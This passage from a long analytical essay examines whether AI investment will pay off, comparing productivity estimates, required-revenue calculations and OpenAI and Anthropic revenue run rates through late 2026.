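The reply is strongest where the law requires an accountable person, as in medicine, and weaker where a new company can build its work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones. Patel's AI-run competitors would be an extreme example of such companies. Electrification also sped up when owners built new factories, and a software company is much cheaper to start than a factory.

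### Acemoglu's sum

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated how much AI would add to productivity. His calculation uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that if tasks making up 1% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.1% fewer resources. To find the total gain from AI, Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks it would affect by the average cost saving on them.

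Acemoglu based the share of tasks on two sources. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had rated which tasks language models could speed up, and he calculated that these made up 19.9% of the economy. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that companies could profitably automate about 23% of suitable tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two figures gives 4.6%. He based the saving on two experiments with early chatbots, in which workers' productivity or speed improved by an average of 27%. Labor accounts for a little over half the cost of the affected tasks, so the total saving on them is 14.4%.

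Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, over the ten years. Acemoglu considered this too high because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered it to at most 0.53%. Gross domestic product would rise somewhat more because companies would also invest in equipment. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives that increase as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

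Most of these inputs are out of date. Eloundou and colleagues made their ratings in 2023, before coding agents could carry out whole projects. The experiments used chatbots far weaker than today's. Svanberg's team studied computer vision, where a company often has to build a system for one job, whereas a single language model can do thousands. The table repeats the calculation with higher inputs, which are illustrative rather than estimates.

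| | Acemoglu, 2024 | Higher inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could speed up, as a share of the economy | 19.9% | 40% |
| Portion that companies profitably automate in ten years | 23% | 50% |
| **Share of tasks affected** | **4.6%** | **20%** |
| Labor saved on those tasks | 27% | 50% |
| Labor's share of their cost | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| **Average cost saving** | **14.4%** | **27%** |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **5.4%** |

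The result is eight times as large, but still only about half a percentage point a year. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, so this would be a substantial boost, but well short of explosive growth. More of the increase comes from the share of tasks affected than from the saving on each task. That share depends heavily on adoption, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the delays.

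In a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, a gain of 0.66% is worth about $660 billion a year once it has fully arrived. The experiments measured workers' time and didn't deduct the price of the AI, so customers and AI companies would have to divide that amount. A lab that earned $300 billion a year, which is in the range Williams thinks Anthropic needs, would take almost half of it. With the higher inputs, the total is $5.4 trillion, and the same lab would need less than 6%. AI revenue could exceed these totals, because people also pay for AI they enjoy using, and companies may pay for years before they save anything.

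Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, and Acemoglu's method leaves out some of the largest possible ones. The method counts cost savings on existing tasks, so it would miss a new industry or an AI that speeds up science. Acemoglu also has doubts about these new uses, and told MIT that nobody yet knows which applications will change how people work. But anyone who expects AI to automate most work will reject his method, whatever numbers go into it.

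### Full automation around 2040

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds an intermediate view. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, he expects AI to do all human work eventually, with a median date of 2040.

He disagrees with people who expect it sooner mainly about whether AI can improve itself through software alone. In that scenario, AI researchers with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data find ever more efficient ways to use them. Each improvement helps them find the next, and they might make ten years of progress in six months. In Patel's November debate, Erdil argued that the evidence is too weak to consider this likely within three years. If he is right, progress will continue to depend on building more data centers and collecting more data.

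Even so, Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry about as fast as a person.

His forecast has also moved earlier. Patel's April 2025 interview with Erdil and his business partner, Tamay Besiroglu, opened with their view that human-level AI was another three decades away, or around 2055. Human-level AI and full automation may not be quite the same milestone, but the forecast appears to have moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months. If it keeps shortening at anything like that rate, this view will soon be hard to distinguish from Amodei's.

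Narayanan and Kapoor think useful models already exist but customers are slow to change, whereas Erdil thinks the models still need to improve a lot. Labs could do more to shorten the delay Erdil describes, by building better models, than to speed up customers.

### Why a slow spread can still justify heavy investment

Someone who expects a long wait can still think the world should spend far more on AI now. Erdil and Besiroglu previously ran Epoch AI, which released a model of the whole process called *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three linked parts:

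1. Investment in chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", a measure that combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently software uses it.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do, and run more copies of itself on each.
3. Automation raises economic output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model and praised its realistic treatment of technology. For example, in the model a better chip design improves only the chips that companies buy afterward, while better software improves every chip already in use.

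GATE's users can make full automation harder to reach or raise the cost of expanding quickly. The model then calculates how much to invest each year to give people the most valuable consumption over time. The best level of AI investment is usually very large, and in one set of results it was $25 trillion for 2025, according to Epoch AI. Stargate, the data center project that OpenAI announced that year, had a budget of $500 billion, a fiftieth as much. Investment stayed above a fifth of the economy's output even when the simulated investors were unsure how much compute full automation would take.

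Suppose that from 2040 AI could do work worth $50 trillion a year, roughly the world's wage bill, and that investors discount future income by 10% a year. The first year's work would be worth about $13 trillion today. Even with a one-in-ten chance of success, it would be worth $1.3 trillion, more than all of Anthropic's commitments, and there would be further benefits every year after that. Waiting until 2039 to start building wouldn't work, because expanding in a rush is expensive and the research that makes automation possible needs compute before then.

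GATE is better evidence for that logic than for any particular number. With its default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. That figure astonished the hosts of *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, since growth is normally around 3%. The forecast depends on $25 trillion of investment in 2025, which didn't happen, so the economy's actual growth can't properly test it. But the model leaves out shortages of training data and treats the list of tasks in the economy as fixed. Epoch AI recognizes that it can't include every bottleneck, but worries that adding more just to make the results less extreme would mean choosing the answer in advance.

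GATE also leaves out individual labs. A single hypothetical planner makes every investment and weighs it against the benefits to everyone. A real lab receives only what its customers pay, and competition may leave most of the benefit with those customers. The planner also has no creditors, so it can wait until 2040, but Anthropic has about $70.7 billion of commitments due by September 2027. If adoption is slow, the data centers could therefore benefit the world overall and still bankrupt some of the companies that paid for them.

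## The view that spending exceeds the likely returns

Some investors and economists think companies are spending more on AI than they will earn back. A few think AI isn't useful enough to repay the spending. Others expect AI to change the economy profoundly but its backers to lose money anyway, as the backers of British railways did in the 1840s and those of fiber-optic cable did around 2000. Both groups calculate how much revenue the data centers would have to bring in to justify the spending.

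### Doubts about usefulness

In the newsletter essay *AI Had Better Work Out*, Zitron (2026) calls generative AI's impact on the global economy "dubious". *Portents Of Doom*, a July 2026 blog post, attributes much of the demand for AI to subsidized prices that AI companies can no longer afford to offer.

Acemoglu's estimate is the strongest numerical support for this view. Several estimates below put the AI revenue needed by 2030 at more than $2 trillion a year, and customers won't keep paying that much for the $660 billion of benefits he estimates. The objection mostly disappears if his estimate is recalculated with the higher inputs tried earlier.

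The subsidy argument doesn't fit Anthropic's accounts well. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was about twice its spending on compute, including training, so on average it wasn't selling below cost. Some of its customers might be, though, because Anthropic's figures don't distinguish startups that use investors' money to resell Claude at a loss from other buyers.

### A useful technology can be a bad investment

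AI could be very useful and still lose money for its investors, because competition can push prices below cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center costs $100 to build and run, and its customers get $300 worth of work out of it. A sole owner might charge $200 and double its money. If rivals build similar data centers and the price falls to $80, each owner loses $20 and its customers gain $220.

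Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was similar. *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, argues that investors had reliable figures showing that demand for rail travel would not produce the profits they expected. They ignored the figures until the lines opened and the profits failed to appear, though the country kept the railways.

Fiber-optic cable is the closer parallel, because demand grew extremely fast and still fell short of what companies had built for. In the late 1990s, many telecom executives believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Companies that had built for the faster rate, such as WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002, and later internet businesses got cheap capacity. Rapid growth in AI revenue therefore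 doesn't show that the spending will pay off, because revenue may still grow more slowly than the builders assumed.

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez argues that financiers regularly overbuild a new technology's infrastructure, a crash follows, and the wider economy then spends decades putting the infrastructure to use. She bases this pattern on a handful of technologies that all succeeded, and it doesn't predict when the next crash will come. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a railroad-style bust could strengthen the dominant firms by letting them absorb their rivals.

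David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia thinks data centers are a worse investment than railways. Only so many tracks fit between San Francisco and Los Angeles, so their owner can charge well above cost, whereas data center owners compete with many companies that rent out similar chips by the hour. According to Fortune (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a related comparison with airlines, which are useful but earn thin margins. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, unlike railway track. Much of the fiber-optic cable laid in 2000 was still usable when demand caught up, but a chip bought in 2026 may be nearly worthless by 2031.

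### Cahn's method

Cahn set out the best-known version of the required-revenue calculation in Sequoia's *AI’s $600B Question*, published in June 2024. It has three steps:

1. Take the annual run rate of sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. The $600 billion result implies about $150 billion.
2. Double it, because chips are about half the cost of a data center. Energy, buildings and backup generators make up the rest. This gives $300 billion.
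3. Double it again, so that the companies using the chips earn a 50% gross margin. This gives $600 billion.

Cahn then subtracted the AI revenue he had found or assumed, including a generous $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. That left a shortfall of $500 billion, up from $125 billion nine months earlier.

*Is AI a bubble?*, an investor's post on X (Henrikh, 2026), puts Nvidia's current revenue at $96.2 billion a quarter. That is about $385 billion a year, including some sales unrelated to AI. Doubling the annual figure twice gives $1.54 trillion.

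A different starting point gives nearly the same answer. Zhang's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*, reports that Goldman Sachs expects spending on AI infrastructure to rise by about 60% to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Spending in 2026 would therefore be around $800 billion. That figure already covers whole data centers, so it needs only the second doubling, which gives $1.6 trillion.

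The research group Exponential View thinks the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, You and Bye reported in August 2026. That is about 13% of the requirement. In June 2024, OpenAI was earning $3.4 billion a year and had most of the AI revenue that Cahn could observe, so sales were perhaps 1% of what he thought the industry needed. The shortfall in dollars has still grown since then, to more than $1.3 trillion.

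Comparing the two numbers directly is a little unfair, however, because the $1.54 trillion is what one year's purchases must earn over their whole working life. The table spreads that revenue over those years and varies the margin. It starts from $770 billion of costs and assumes, for simplicity, that everything wears out at the same time as the chips.

| Gross margin of the companies using the chips | Chips last 3 years | Chips last 5 years | Chips last 6 years |
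|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $367 billion a year | $220 billion a year | $183 billion a year |
| 50% | $513 billion a year | $308 billion a year | $257 billion a year |
| 70% | $856 billion a year | $513 billion a year | $428 billion a year |

The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, and the lowest is less than today's market. But the table covers only one year of building. If companies spend the same amount every year and chips last five years, after five years they have five years of building to pay for, and the annual requirement is back at $1.54 trillion. The required-revenue argument is therefore mostly about what happens if the spending continues.

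### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Cahn's method counts only the revenue needed to recover the outlay, with no return to investors for the wait. JPMorgan included a return in its November 2025 estimate, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that earning 10% on AI investment through 2030 would take about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", equivalent to about $35 a month from every iPhone user. That revenue would have to last far longer than the equipment, which needs replacing every few years.

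That September, the consultancy Bain & Company published a much higher figure in *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025). It estimated that $2 trillion in annual revenue would be needed by 2030, and expected the world to fall $800 billion short. Bain assumed 200 gigawatts of AI computing demand and $500 billion a year of capital spending, according to IT Brief UK. The shortfall would remain even if American companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them in areas such as sales and research.

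Spending has already passed the level Bain assumed. Goldman expects six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to spend an average of $863 billion a year on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. At Bain's ratio of four dollars of annual revenue for each dollar of annual spending, they would need about $3.5 trillion in revenue a year.

Goldman's own requirement, from September 2026, is far lower. It calculated what the six companies must earn in 2028–2030 for a 15% return on the $1.73 trillion they will spend in 2026–2027. Zhao's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*, also for Wallstreetcn, gives enough of the assumptions to reproduce the calculation.

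| What the revenue must cover | Per year, 2028–2030 |
|---|---|
| Profit after tax | $130 billion |
| Tax | $34 billion |
| Wear on chips (5 years) and buildings (15 years) | $276 billion |
| Power, staff and upkeep | $34 billion |
| **Revenue needed** | **about $474 billion** |

Over three years that comes to $1.42 trillion. If chips last three years instead of five, the annual figure rises to about $635 billion. The 15% profit is also less demanding than it sounds, because Goldman applied it to one average year of spending, $863 billion, rather than the full $1.73 trillion. This is partly justified because the equipment loses value as it ages, but a 15% profit on the full amount would require about $1.9 trillion over the three years.

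This is what the six companies must earn, mostly by renting out computing capacity. A lab that rents it has to charge its own customers more than it pays. Cahn's second doubling accounts for that markup, and it means those customers would need to spend about $950 billion a year. That may be achievable, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would average slightly over $900 billion across 2028–2030 if it only doubled each year. But Goldman expects the six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion in those three years, which their revenue would also have to cover.

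Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, are more pessimistic. In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), they estimate that the same six companies have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. They discount future revenue at each company's cost of capital, so later revenue counts for less. On that basis, the companies need $2.4 trillion in revenue over the next six years to break even, or $3.8 trillion to match the returns on their existing businesses. They would have to earn $520–850 billion of that in the next year, at least three times what they earned this year. If planned spending through 2030 is included, they need $13.1–18.7 trillion over ten years, the low end of which is roughly what they earned from all their businesses in the past ten years.

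Callum Williams of *The Economist* compared several independent estimates, which cluster at $2.4–3.0 trillion of additional annual revenue by 2030, according to *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026). The two labs would reach that range on their own in 2029 if their revenue tripled every year. If it only doubled, other companies would have to supply at least a third of the total.

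Bernstein and Cummings describe the target as five to six times current AI revenue on the loosest assumptions, which implies that the industry already earns around $500 billion. The target is 12 to 15 times current revenue if Exponential View's figure of $200 billion is used instead. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach (2026) found that published figures for business spending on AI run from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, depending on what they include. Any estimate of how many times AI revenue must grow therefore depends on how current revenue is counted.

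### What skeptics say about the growth since 2024

Bernstein and Cummings first called AI a bubble in October 2025. They accept that revenue has grown since then, but say spending has grown faster, widening the gap. They say the investment firm GMO and the economist Paul Krugman are also worried about a bubble.

Their doubts are about timing more than usefulness. In *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026), Cummings says that trillions of dollars of profits are available, "just not in this super-accelerated timeline" that the investments require. Peck notes that the two economists assume the cost of capital won't rise much, although interest rates are now rising. Higher rates would further increase the revenue required.

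Later figures weaken part of their evidence. They pointed out in October that Anthropic had lost $1.76 for each dollar of revenue in 2025, more than double Uber's rate of loss in 2016. But its operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was about four cents per dollar of revenue, according to Anthropic's later filing. OpenAI lost $1.60 per dollar in 2025, by their reading of leaked accounts, and has not published comparable figures since.

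The investor Paul Kedrosky argued in the March 2026 podcast *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* that AI is one of history's largest investment bubbles, despite its potential to transform the economy. The host, Derek Thompson, had once agreed, but had begun to doubt this view because people were adopting AI agents so quickly and revenue was rising so fast.

In a Bank of America survey from November 2026, a record net 38% of fund managers said companies were overinvesting in AI, and 52% expected at least one of the largest builders to announce a spending cut within six months. Stringham cites the survey in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) and thinks the fund managers are right to ask when the spending will pay off. Stringham helps mid-sized companies adopt AI and sees many budgets driven more by fear of falling behind than by any business problem.

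### Future targets and uncounted revenue

The simplest reply is that data centers being built in 2026 will earn most of their money in 2027 and later, so their cost should not be compared with today's sales. Goldman puts the six companies' AI spending in 2023–2025 at $633 billion. Assuming Cahn's 50% margin and a five-year life, that equipment needs to support about $250 billion of sales a year, which isn't far above the current market. The comparison is rough and ignores the low sales of the early years, which later sales must make up for, but it suggests that most of the revenue shortfall comes from capacity that has yet to open.

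Current prices are also well above what Goldman's target requires. To meet it, the six companies need about $11.6 billion a year from each gigawatt of capacity. Morgan Stanley, as Zhao reports, assumes that renting out chips brings in about $22.9 billion. Amazon told investors that its servers pay for themselves in about three years and last five or six. These returns depend on prices holding up as far more capacity opens.

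A second reply is that counts of AI revenue leave out what AI adds to older products. Meta, which makes its money mainly from advertising, will account for $309 billion of the spending in Goldman's calculation. If better models help Meta choose better ads, the gain is counted as advertising revenue. Bernstein and Cummings acknowledge that it is hard to say how much of a big technology company's revenue comes from AI.

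This point is fair but difficult to test, because a company can attribute any growth it chooses to AI. Some of the spending is also defensive. Google, for example, may need AI to stop chatbots from taking its search business. That could be an excellent reason for Google to invest, but keeping existing revenue doesn't add to the industry's total.

Signed contracts are firmer evidence. By mid-2026 the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google had $1.69 trillion of unfilled orders, up 152% in a year. To meet Goldman's target, the three companies need about $1 trillion over 2028–2030, or 59% of those orders. But a large part of the backlog comes from a few AI labs that rely on investors to pay their bills. Cloud companies can count the labs' contracts as future revenue, but the labs still have to find paying customers for what they do with the computers.

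## How fast revenue is growing, and what drives it

By You and Bye's count, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose fiftyfold, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026. Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic had a weak late summer and a strong October, while OpenAI reportedly didn't grow in October or November.

### Run rates since 2023

The table combines company statements, Anthropic's filing and press reports. Ehsan took Anthropic's October figure from the filing and calculated the September one from it. Anthropic disclosed the $9 billion, $30 billion and $47 billion figures, according to Futurum Group. The older OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), which draws on public statements and news reports. Reporters saw OpenAI's $50 billion figure for September in documents the company gave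 investors, and unnamed sources gave the same figure for November.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $0.2 billion* | – | – |
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5.5 billion* | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $4 billion | $17 billion |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion* | $9 billion | $30 billion |
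| Around April 1, 2026 | $25 billion* | $30 billion | $55 billion |
| Late May 2026 | – | $47 billion | – |
| End of July–August 2026 | just over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion |
| October 31, 2026 | – | $81 billion | – |
| November 30, 2026 | $50 billion | – | – |

The starred figures are calculations. The March 2023 figure is derived from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI was then growing 13.8-fold a year, and the others are the total for both labs minus Anthropic's run rate. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic books cloud sales gross and OpenAI books them net.

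### Press figures that didn't hold up

Anthropic's later filing rules out the run rate of more than $100 billion that the press reported in September. That run rate would require revenue of at least $8.3 billion a month. Anthropic booked $16.956 billion in the whole third quarter, so earning $8.3 billion in September would mean it averaged only about $4.3 billion a month in July and August, well below the roughly $5.4 billion it was already earning in July.

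The confusion over OpenAI's revenue had larger consequences. In late September, Axios and other outlets reported a run rate of about $70 billion. In early October, the *Financial Times* reported that it was close to $50 billion, citing documents OpenAI had shared with its backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The Nasdaq fell 1.25% on the news, and shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell further.

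Reporters disagree about why OpenAI's annualized revenue was overstated at $70 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, attributes the figure to a miscalculation. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, cites unnamed sources who said it was deliberately "grossed up" to include the cloud companies' share of sales, because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's. Mills's account for Axios seems more likely, since Axios had published the $70 billion figure itself and went back to find out where it came from.

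The adjustment is large but possible. If OpenAI books about $20 of every $100 that customers spend through its cloud partner, as it did under the terms in force in June, a $20 billion difference implies $25 billion a year in sales through that partner. The adjustment would also put the two labs almost level at the end of September, at $70 billion and $71 billion on Anthropic's method. Outsiders can't check the adjustment, and OpenAI had a reason to prefer the higher number.

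Press reports of quarterly revenue have been much more accurate. Before Anthropic filed, newspapers reported that its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter and $16.8 billion in the third. The filing implies $4.73 billion for the first and gives $16.96 billion for the third, so both reports were within 2%. OpenAI's reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is probably about right too. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one unnamed person, but Bloomberg had its own sources and *The Wall Street Journal* saw documents.

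Growth rates can mislead even when the revenue figures are right. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but InterCapital quotes Amodei as telling CNBC that the company grew "80-fold" in that quarter. He was presumably giving an annualized rate, because a company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

### Has growth slowed?

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's growth sped up from 18% to almost 50% over the same period, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The table converts these rates, and some changes in run rate, to an annual pace. For quarterly rates, this means raising the growth factor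 to the fourth power, so 47% growth in a quarter becomes 1.47⁴, or about 4.7 times a year.

| | Change | If it continued for a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Revenue, first to second quarter | +144% | 36-fold |
| Revenue, second to third quarter | +47% | 4.6-fold |
| Run rate, late May to end of July | +38% | 7-fold |
| Run rate, end of July to end of September | +9% | 1.7-fold |
| Run rate, October | +14% | 4.9-fold |
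| **OpenAI** | | |
| Revenue, first to second quarter | +18% | 1.9-fold |
| Revenue, second to third quarter | almost +50% | 5-fold |
| Run rate, end of September to end of November | about 0% | no growth |

The run rates show a sharper slowdown at Anthropic than the quarterly revenue does. If Anthropic had stayed at July's run rate through September, it would have booked about $16.25 billion in the third quarter, 41% more than in the second. Most of the third quarter's growth had therefore happened by the end of July. August and September together added only $6 billion to the run rate, and then October added $10 billion. You and Bye warn against taking calculations over such short periods literally, because the dates and figures are uncertain. Holidays may also have reduced use in August.

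Because of the same lag, the next set of results will overstate current growth. If OpenAI's run rate stays at $50 billion through December, it will book $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter and report quarterly growth of 25%, even though its sales will not have risen since September. Anthropic would report growth of about 19% if its sales stayed at October's level.

A single lab's revenue growth can also change because customers switch suppliers, even when overall demand doesn't change. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter partly because users disliked several of its models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. The two labs' combined revenue, which removes the effect of switching between them, grew about 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third. Growth in demand for the two labs therefore slowed, but far less than Anthropic's figures alone suggest.

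Growth appears to have slowed again since. If OpenAI's run rate did not change in October, the combined run rate reached about $131 billion at the end of that month, 25% more than in August. That is an annual pace of 2.4- to 2.9-fold, depending on which summer date the August figure applies to. The two companies together grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a 7.5-fold annual pace in the first part of 2026. The recent pace is the slowest since the start of 2024, though not by much, and lies between the doubling and tripling paths described earlier.

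The evidence that OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing is weaker than the evidence for Anthropic's slowdown. It comes from people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, as summarized in Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). One of them said that the $50 billion run rate at the end of November was 20% below what OpenAI had hoped for, which implies a target of around $62 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the same figure without naming a source, but applies the 20% shortfall to the quarter's performance. These may well be two versions of the same report.

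OpenAI replied that its advertising business is growing rapidly and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity. Neither claim contradicts the report. Landymore describes OpenAI's run rate as combining subscriptions with a projection of customers' usage, so the figure may exclude advertising. If it includes advertising, then either advertising is still small or other revenue shrank.

Anthropic has told investors to expect slower growth. Its first filing said that revenue growth would fall from its historical pace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic files for Nasdaq listing and says revenue growth will slow* (2026). The version filed on November 10 warns that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply, Ehsan reported. It contains no forecast. Such warnings are routine, but this one is almost certainly right, because another year at the second quarter's pace would have taken Anthropic's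 annual revenue to $1.6 trillion.

Some of the slowdown came from Anthropic's own pricing decisions. Nolan reported that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have risen about 52% instead of 47% if customers had used the models just as much, though they probably would have used them less at the higher prices. OpenAI was cutting prices aggressively at the same time, and Bloomberg's reporters counted those cuts among the reasons OpenAI's revenue grew faster.

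### Where the new revenue comes from

Coding agents are the most likely cause of the surge that began in late 2025. A chatbot gives one answer to a question, but an agent fixing a bug may read dozens of files, write a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again. The customer pays for the text processed at every step. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said that customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, and that each task uses more tokens.

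Some of the heaviest users of coding agents are OpenAI's own researchers. Their usage, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The researchers don't pay for it, but an ordinary company would notice the bill long before its usage had doubled ten times. Still, there's little sign that programmers at today's typical level of use are running out of work to give the models.

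Businesses, which buy most of this coding work, account for a growing share of the two labs' combined sales. Morningstar's analyst said businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, slightly below InterCapital's estimate. Anthropic's share of the labs' combined run rate rose from about 15% at the start of 2025 to 59% by September 2026, which would have shifted the total toward business customers even if Anthropic's own mix had stayed the same. OpenAI is also moving toward business customers, and The Information's source attributed the company's strong third quarter to enterprise products as well as newer models.

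Anthropic's filing also gives some idea of how much growth came from existing customers. Rijo reported that the company's net revenue retention was about 900% on September 30. As usually defined, this means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who have since left, now pay about nine times as much in total.

Anthropic booked $1.382 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If all the customers behind that revenue had increased their spending ninefold, they would have paid $12.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That leaves about $4.5 billion, or 27% of that quarter's revenue, from customers who joined in between. The real split could differ substantially, since Anthropic may leave individual subscribers out of the ninefold figure or calculate it over a different period. But more spending by existing customers was probably the larger source of growth.

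Ehsan notes that the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Many of them may not be new customers, since a company that spent $12,000 last year and nine times as much this year would now be included. More than 1,900 customers now pay over $1 million, and about 250 pay over $10 million.

Growth that depends on existing customers using more can stop quickly, because most of them haven't committed to increasing their use. Morningstar's analyst called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual." This may already have happened at OpenAI. The *Journal*'s sources blamed its flat autumn on customers who had not increased their spending.

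### Better models or wider use

Either progress in the models or wider use of what they can already do could explain all of this growth. Growth from wider use alone levels off once a product runs out of new buyers, but growth from progress can continue for as long as the models keep getting better at things customers want.

Suppose today's models could eventually earn $100 billion a year, and customers take five years to adopt them almost completely. The table compares that market with one where better models raise potential revenue by half every year. The figures are invented, and the example assumes customers adopt new abilities as readily as old ones.

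| Year | Share of potential revenue reached | Market stays at $100 billion | Market grows by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | 25% | $25 billion | $38 billion |
| 3 | 50% | $50 billion | $113 billion |
| 4 | 75% | $75 billion | $253 billion |
| 5 | 90% | $90 billion | $456 billion |

Growth slows in both cases. In the fixed market it falls from 150% in the second year to 20% in the fifth, and then toward zero. In the growing market it falls from 275% to 80% over the same period, and then toward 50%. The slowdown of autumn 2026 is therefore compatible with either case. To tell them apart, we would need to know the rate at which growth settles, which a few months of data can't show.

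The two labs' revenue growth accelerated before it slowed, from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and faster still in early 2026. A single standard S-curve can't produce this pattern, because its percentage growth is proportional to the share of buyers who have yet to adopt, so it is highest at the beginning and only falls. Something must have enlarged the market, and coding agents are the obvious candidate.

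Real adoption doesn't follow the textbook curve exactly, and Anthropic's gross booking of revenue slightly inflates the combined growth as Anthropic's share of the total rises. The two labs did not grow simply by taking business from smaller rivals, because those rivals had little to take. According to You and Bye, every other company that only develops models had a run rate below $1 billion in late 2025 or 2026.

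OpenAI's autumn sales look like more evidence that progress in models, rather than diffusion, drives revenue growth. Diffusion should have kept sales rising in October and November as more people adopted OpenAI's existing models, but sales reportedly stopped growing. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) links this to a new model that disappointed customers. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 only in mid-November, so the model can't explain a flat October. At most, it failed to provide the boost OpenAI had been counting on for the end of the quarter.

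Some customers may also have gone to Anthropic, whose run rate rose by $10 billion in October. A lab's sales depend on what its models can do and how they compare with rivals' models, so a disappointing release can hurt one company while the market keeps growing.

We also can't tell from Anthropic's retention rate whether revenue is growing because of progress or diffusion. If a bank spends nine times as much on Claude as it did a year ago, its ten programmers may be handing over whole projects that the old model couldn't do, which would be progress. The bank may instead have given the same tool to ninety programmers, which would be diffusion within a single customer.

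Telling these apart would require Anthropic to publish how many people use Claude at each customer and how much each person uses it. Sales of older models would also help, because if customers who stay with last year's model keep buying more of it, better models can't be the reason for that growth. A breakdown by type of work would show whether other uses are starting to grow as coding slows. The same customers' total spending at both labs before and after each new release would show whether better models bring in new money or mostly move it from one lab to the other.

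The retention rate in 2027 will provide part of the answer. The current figure compares September 2026 with a time before the coding surge, when most customers were spending very little. By the middle of 2027, the comparison will be with a period when many of them were already using agents heavily, so the rate will almost certainly fall. If it falls to around 100%, any further growth in Anthropic's revenue will have to come from new customers.

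## How forecasts of revenue and capability have fared

Most forecasters who gave a figure for the labs' 2025 or 2026 revenue guessed too low, sometimes by half or more. Their capability forecasts were closer, though some were too high and others too low. This record somewhat favors the view that revenue will arrive quickly, but it covers only about two years and two companies, and OpenAI's spending has also exceeded its forecast.

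### How people forecast revenue

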